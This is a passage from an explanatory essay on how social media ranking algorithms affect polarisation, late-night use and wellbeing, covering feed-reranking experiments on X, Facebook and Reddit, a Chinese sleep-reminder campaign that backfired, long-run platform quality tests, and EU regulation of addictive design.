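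After a week, people who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group did, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. While scrolling, the first group also reported feeling less angry, by 5 points out of 100, and less sad, by nearly 4. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. Most participants (74%) noticed no change in their experience on X, so probably few of them were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

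The effect on engagement is less clear. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on sessions, time spent, likes or reposts in their 2024 preprint. ScienceBlog, describing the version that *Science* published in November 2025, reports that people in the reduced-exposure group spent somewhat less time on X and liked fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they saw. In the preprint, polarising posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones. If that holds more widely, hostility may not be what keeps people on X, and companies would lose little by showing less of it.

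Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. Their extension altered the feeds of Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 Americans between September 2024 and February 2025. They compared the platforms' own ranking with five alternatives:

- moving constructive posts and comments up
- doing that and also moving insults and outrage down
- replacing political posts with ones that break party stereotypes
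- replacing them with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value
- adding news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics

Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings for their own party and for the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. The most effective alternatives worked by adding news (0.044) and by moving constructive posts up and outrage down (0.042). Moving constructive posts up without moving outrage down had no significant effect, though the researchers couldn't statistically distinguish its effect from that of doing both.

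When outsiders used a browser extension to change people's feeds, active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X. If X had already been choosing the posts that keep people longest, the extension shouldn't have been able to increase active time there. So companies are probably less effective at maximising the time people spend on their platforms than is commonly thought.

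But participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, by 0.038 standard deviations. Adding news and challenging stereotypes caused most of the difference. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that bad news may be unpleasant, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, or that the new posts may have replaced ones they valued. They found no effect on wellbeing or on knowledge of the news.

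This result is awkward for anyone worried about exploitation. The feeds did a little good for society, but users liked them a little less and, on X, used them more. Less hostility between parties is a worthy goal, but a civil feed could still leave Dana wishing she had gone to bed.

Both experiments probably understate the effect a platform could have, because they changed feeds only in desktop browsers, while most people scroll on phones. They also left creators' incentives unchanged, and changing those could help or backfire. If X rewarded constructive posts, some politicians would become more constructive, but others would learn to write insults that the language model scores as compassionate.

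### Buttons, settings and limits

A company could let users choose the goal instead of choosing one itself. Tools for this have become much more flexible. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes one that uses language models to re-rank a feed by any of 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness.

Few people use the controls they already have. Most platforms at the 2023 workshop said that at most a few per cent of their users used any control other than following accounts. According to a 2021 Meta document, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Meta hid the counts for everyone and let people bring them back, 35% left them hidden. Neither figure shows what people want, since most of the 35% may never have looked for the setting. But the difference suggests that the default limits for teenagers in Meta's August 2026 settlement will have a far greater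 effect than the same limits would as an option.

Shirali's model helps explain why people leave controls alone, since steering the algorithm pays only for those who look far enough ahead. A "not interested" button shortens the necessary horizon, but by less as it becomes more of a nuisance. With rewards of 10 for the better item and 8 for a tempting one that holds attention twice as long, the horizons are:

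| Cost of using the button | Interactions the user must look ahead |
|---|---|
| No button | 5 |
| 1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 4.5 |

When using the button takes 4 units of effort, it no longer helps. A company can therefore offer a control but make it nearly useless by putting it three menus deep.

Other users also affect what the algorithm offers. In the model, the algorithm starts with an estimate of what kind of person it is serving. If people like the user are common enough, their habit of refusing tempting items shifts that estimate, and the algorithm offers the better item from the start. If they are rare, each of them has to refuse tempting items in every session to shift the estimate. Someone trying to avoid gambling clips on an app full of keen gamblers would have to do this.

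Even a rarely used button can improve the ranking for everyone, because the platform can learn from the few people who press it. People used Facebook's negative feedback buttons about 0.5% as often as its positive reactions. When the company trained a model on this feedback in 2022 and used the model's predictions in ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3% and the prevalence of viral inflammatory posts fell by 8–10%. People also abuse such buttons, for instance by reporting opponents' posts in large numbers, and some platforms limit how much any one person's reports count.

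Time limits work differently because they don't depend on how well the ranking system models users. The time-limit tool in Allcott and colleagues' experiment cut use by 16% without changing any recommendations, but the apps remained just as hard to put down.

### The sleep reminder that kept people up

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) describe a well-meant design that had the opposite of its intended effect. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record friendly clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. The boost stopped for each user once they had received one of the clips.

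In a sample of 200,000 people, use between 1 and 5 a.m. was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign ended, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues argue that the reminders gave the algorithm new information about users' tastes. Before the campaign, it rarely showed some users celebrity clips, so it had little evidence that these users liked them. The reminders provided that evidence, and the algorithm then recommended more of what celebrity fans tend to watch. After the campaign, recommendations shifted most towards the kinds of content that celebrity fans had already been seeing, including games and anime. Live streams, which the feed's ranking doesn't control, gained no viewing time.

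The explanation fits the data, but the size of the effect is hard to believe. Only 18% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. If the reminders caused the whole difference, a clip that generally lasted under thirty seconds almost doubled night-time use of the app among people who received one because of the boost. The changes in the feed look too small to account for this. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by only 1.5% of its previous level, and games' share by about 4%. In almost every category, viewers also became more likely to watch what the app recommended. Luo and colleagues think the algorithm had become better at choosing within categories, but they can't rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app.

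They describe the result as a better match between users and content, which assumes the extra viewing shows what people want. The study didn't measure whether users were glad to have watched more. Some may have been, but these users were watching videos at three in the morning after a singer they liked had told them to go to bed. Agarwal and colleagues' method might lead to the same mistake, because an effect that lasts eight weeks would count as lasting value.

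The clips also differ from the break reminders in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, which work because they are dull enough for the reflective self to take over. A clip of a charming celebrity is another good video. The plain pop-up in *Can't Stop*, which got people to scroll less, was closer to the reminders in the model. Perhaps the simplest precaution is to keep reminders out of the feed, so that people's responses to them don't affect the ranking algorithm.

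### When satisfied users are good business

The most encouraging commercial evidence comes from long-running tests. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook did the reverse and removed some of its quality rules for a random group of users, most importantly those against clickbait and pages stuffed with ads. These users were seeing about 0.4% more posts after a month, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

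A company can easily miss a reversal like that. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, platforms typically test a new feature for one or two weeks before launch, and judge teams on comparisons lasting six to twelve months. Suppose weaker quality rules raise each user's activity by 0.4% but drive away an extra 0.02% of users every month. Total activity would stay above its old level for 20 months, so the change would look like an improvement in all of those tests.

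So a company that plans for the long term has selfish reasons to care about quality. Those reasons are weaker if dissatisfied users stay, as people may when all their friends are on an app. Cooper and Arnao argue that this is normal in the market, because a new rival starts without the friends, the data or the advertisers. TikTok did break in, but with an even better way of predicting engagement. Cooper and Arnao compare the resulting market to one with many potato chip vendors and few salad bars.

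Satisfaction and revenue also diverge when the people harmed aren't the viewers, as with political hostility, or when they are too few to affect the average. The workshop's participants noted that an average change of 1% across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. A company could lose every user with a serious problem and hardly notice, or it could keep them all and earn more from them than from anyone else. Researchers have tried to address this by optimising for the worst-affected users. One proposed change to YouTube's recommender focused on the 5% of viewers who saw the most unhealthy content instead of the average viewer.

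The published successes may not be typical either. YouTube and Facebook ran these tests themselves, and the tests became public because executives chose to describe them or someone leaked them. The workshop found no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers helps a platform keep its users, although several companies said privately that it sometimes did.

### European rules on addictive design

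Where the market doesn't protect users, governments can require companies to do so and fine those that don't. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, including to minors and to mental wellbeing, and to take reasonable steps to reduce them. The platforms must also offer a version of each feed that doesn't rely on a profile of the user. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

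The Commission's first success was against a TikTok Lite rewards scheme that was unusually easy to judge. The scheme launched in France and Spain in 2024 and let users earn points for tasks such as watching videos, then exchange the points for things like gift cards. The Commission opened proceedings in April. TikTok withdrew the scheme, and in August its promise not to bring it back anywhere in the EU became legally binding.

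In February 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding that the design of TikTok's main app breaks the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It considered TikTok's existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. It suggested changes such as phasing out infinite scroll, introducing effective breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender. TikTok can contest the finding or offer commitments before the Commission makes a final decision.

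This approach avoids some of the problems the Los Angeles jury faced. The Commission doesn't have to show that an app made a particular person ill, or that anyone intended it to. It can ask whether the company looked for a foreseeable risk and did enough about it. But "enough" needs a measure as well. If a company has to show that it offers breaks at night, it could satisfy the rule with a screen that everyone dismisses, or with a celebrity reminder that keeps people watching. The Chinese experiment suggests that the Commission should ask for the results of a randomised trial that continues for at least two months after the change and includes what users say about the time they spent.

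The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which it planned in its work programme to propose in the last quarter of 2026. The act would deal with addictive design through consumer law, which also applies to companies too small for the strictest parts of the Digital Services Act. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree to it, which usually takes more than a year.
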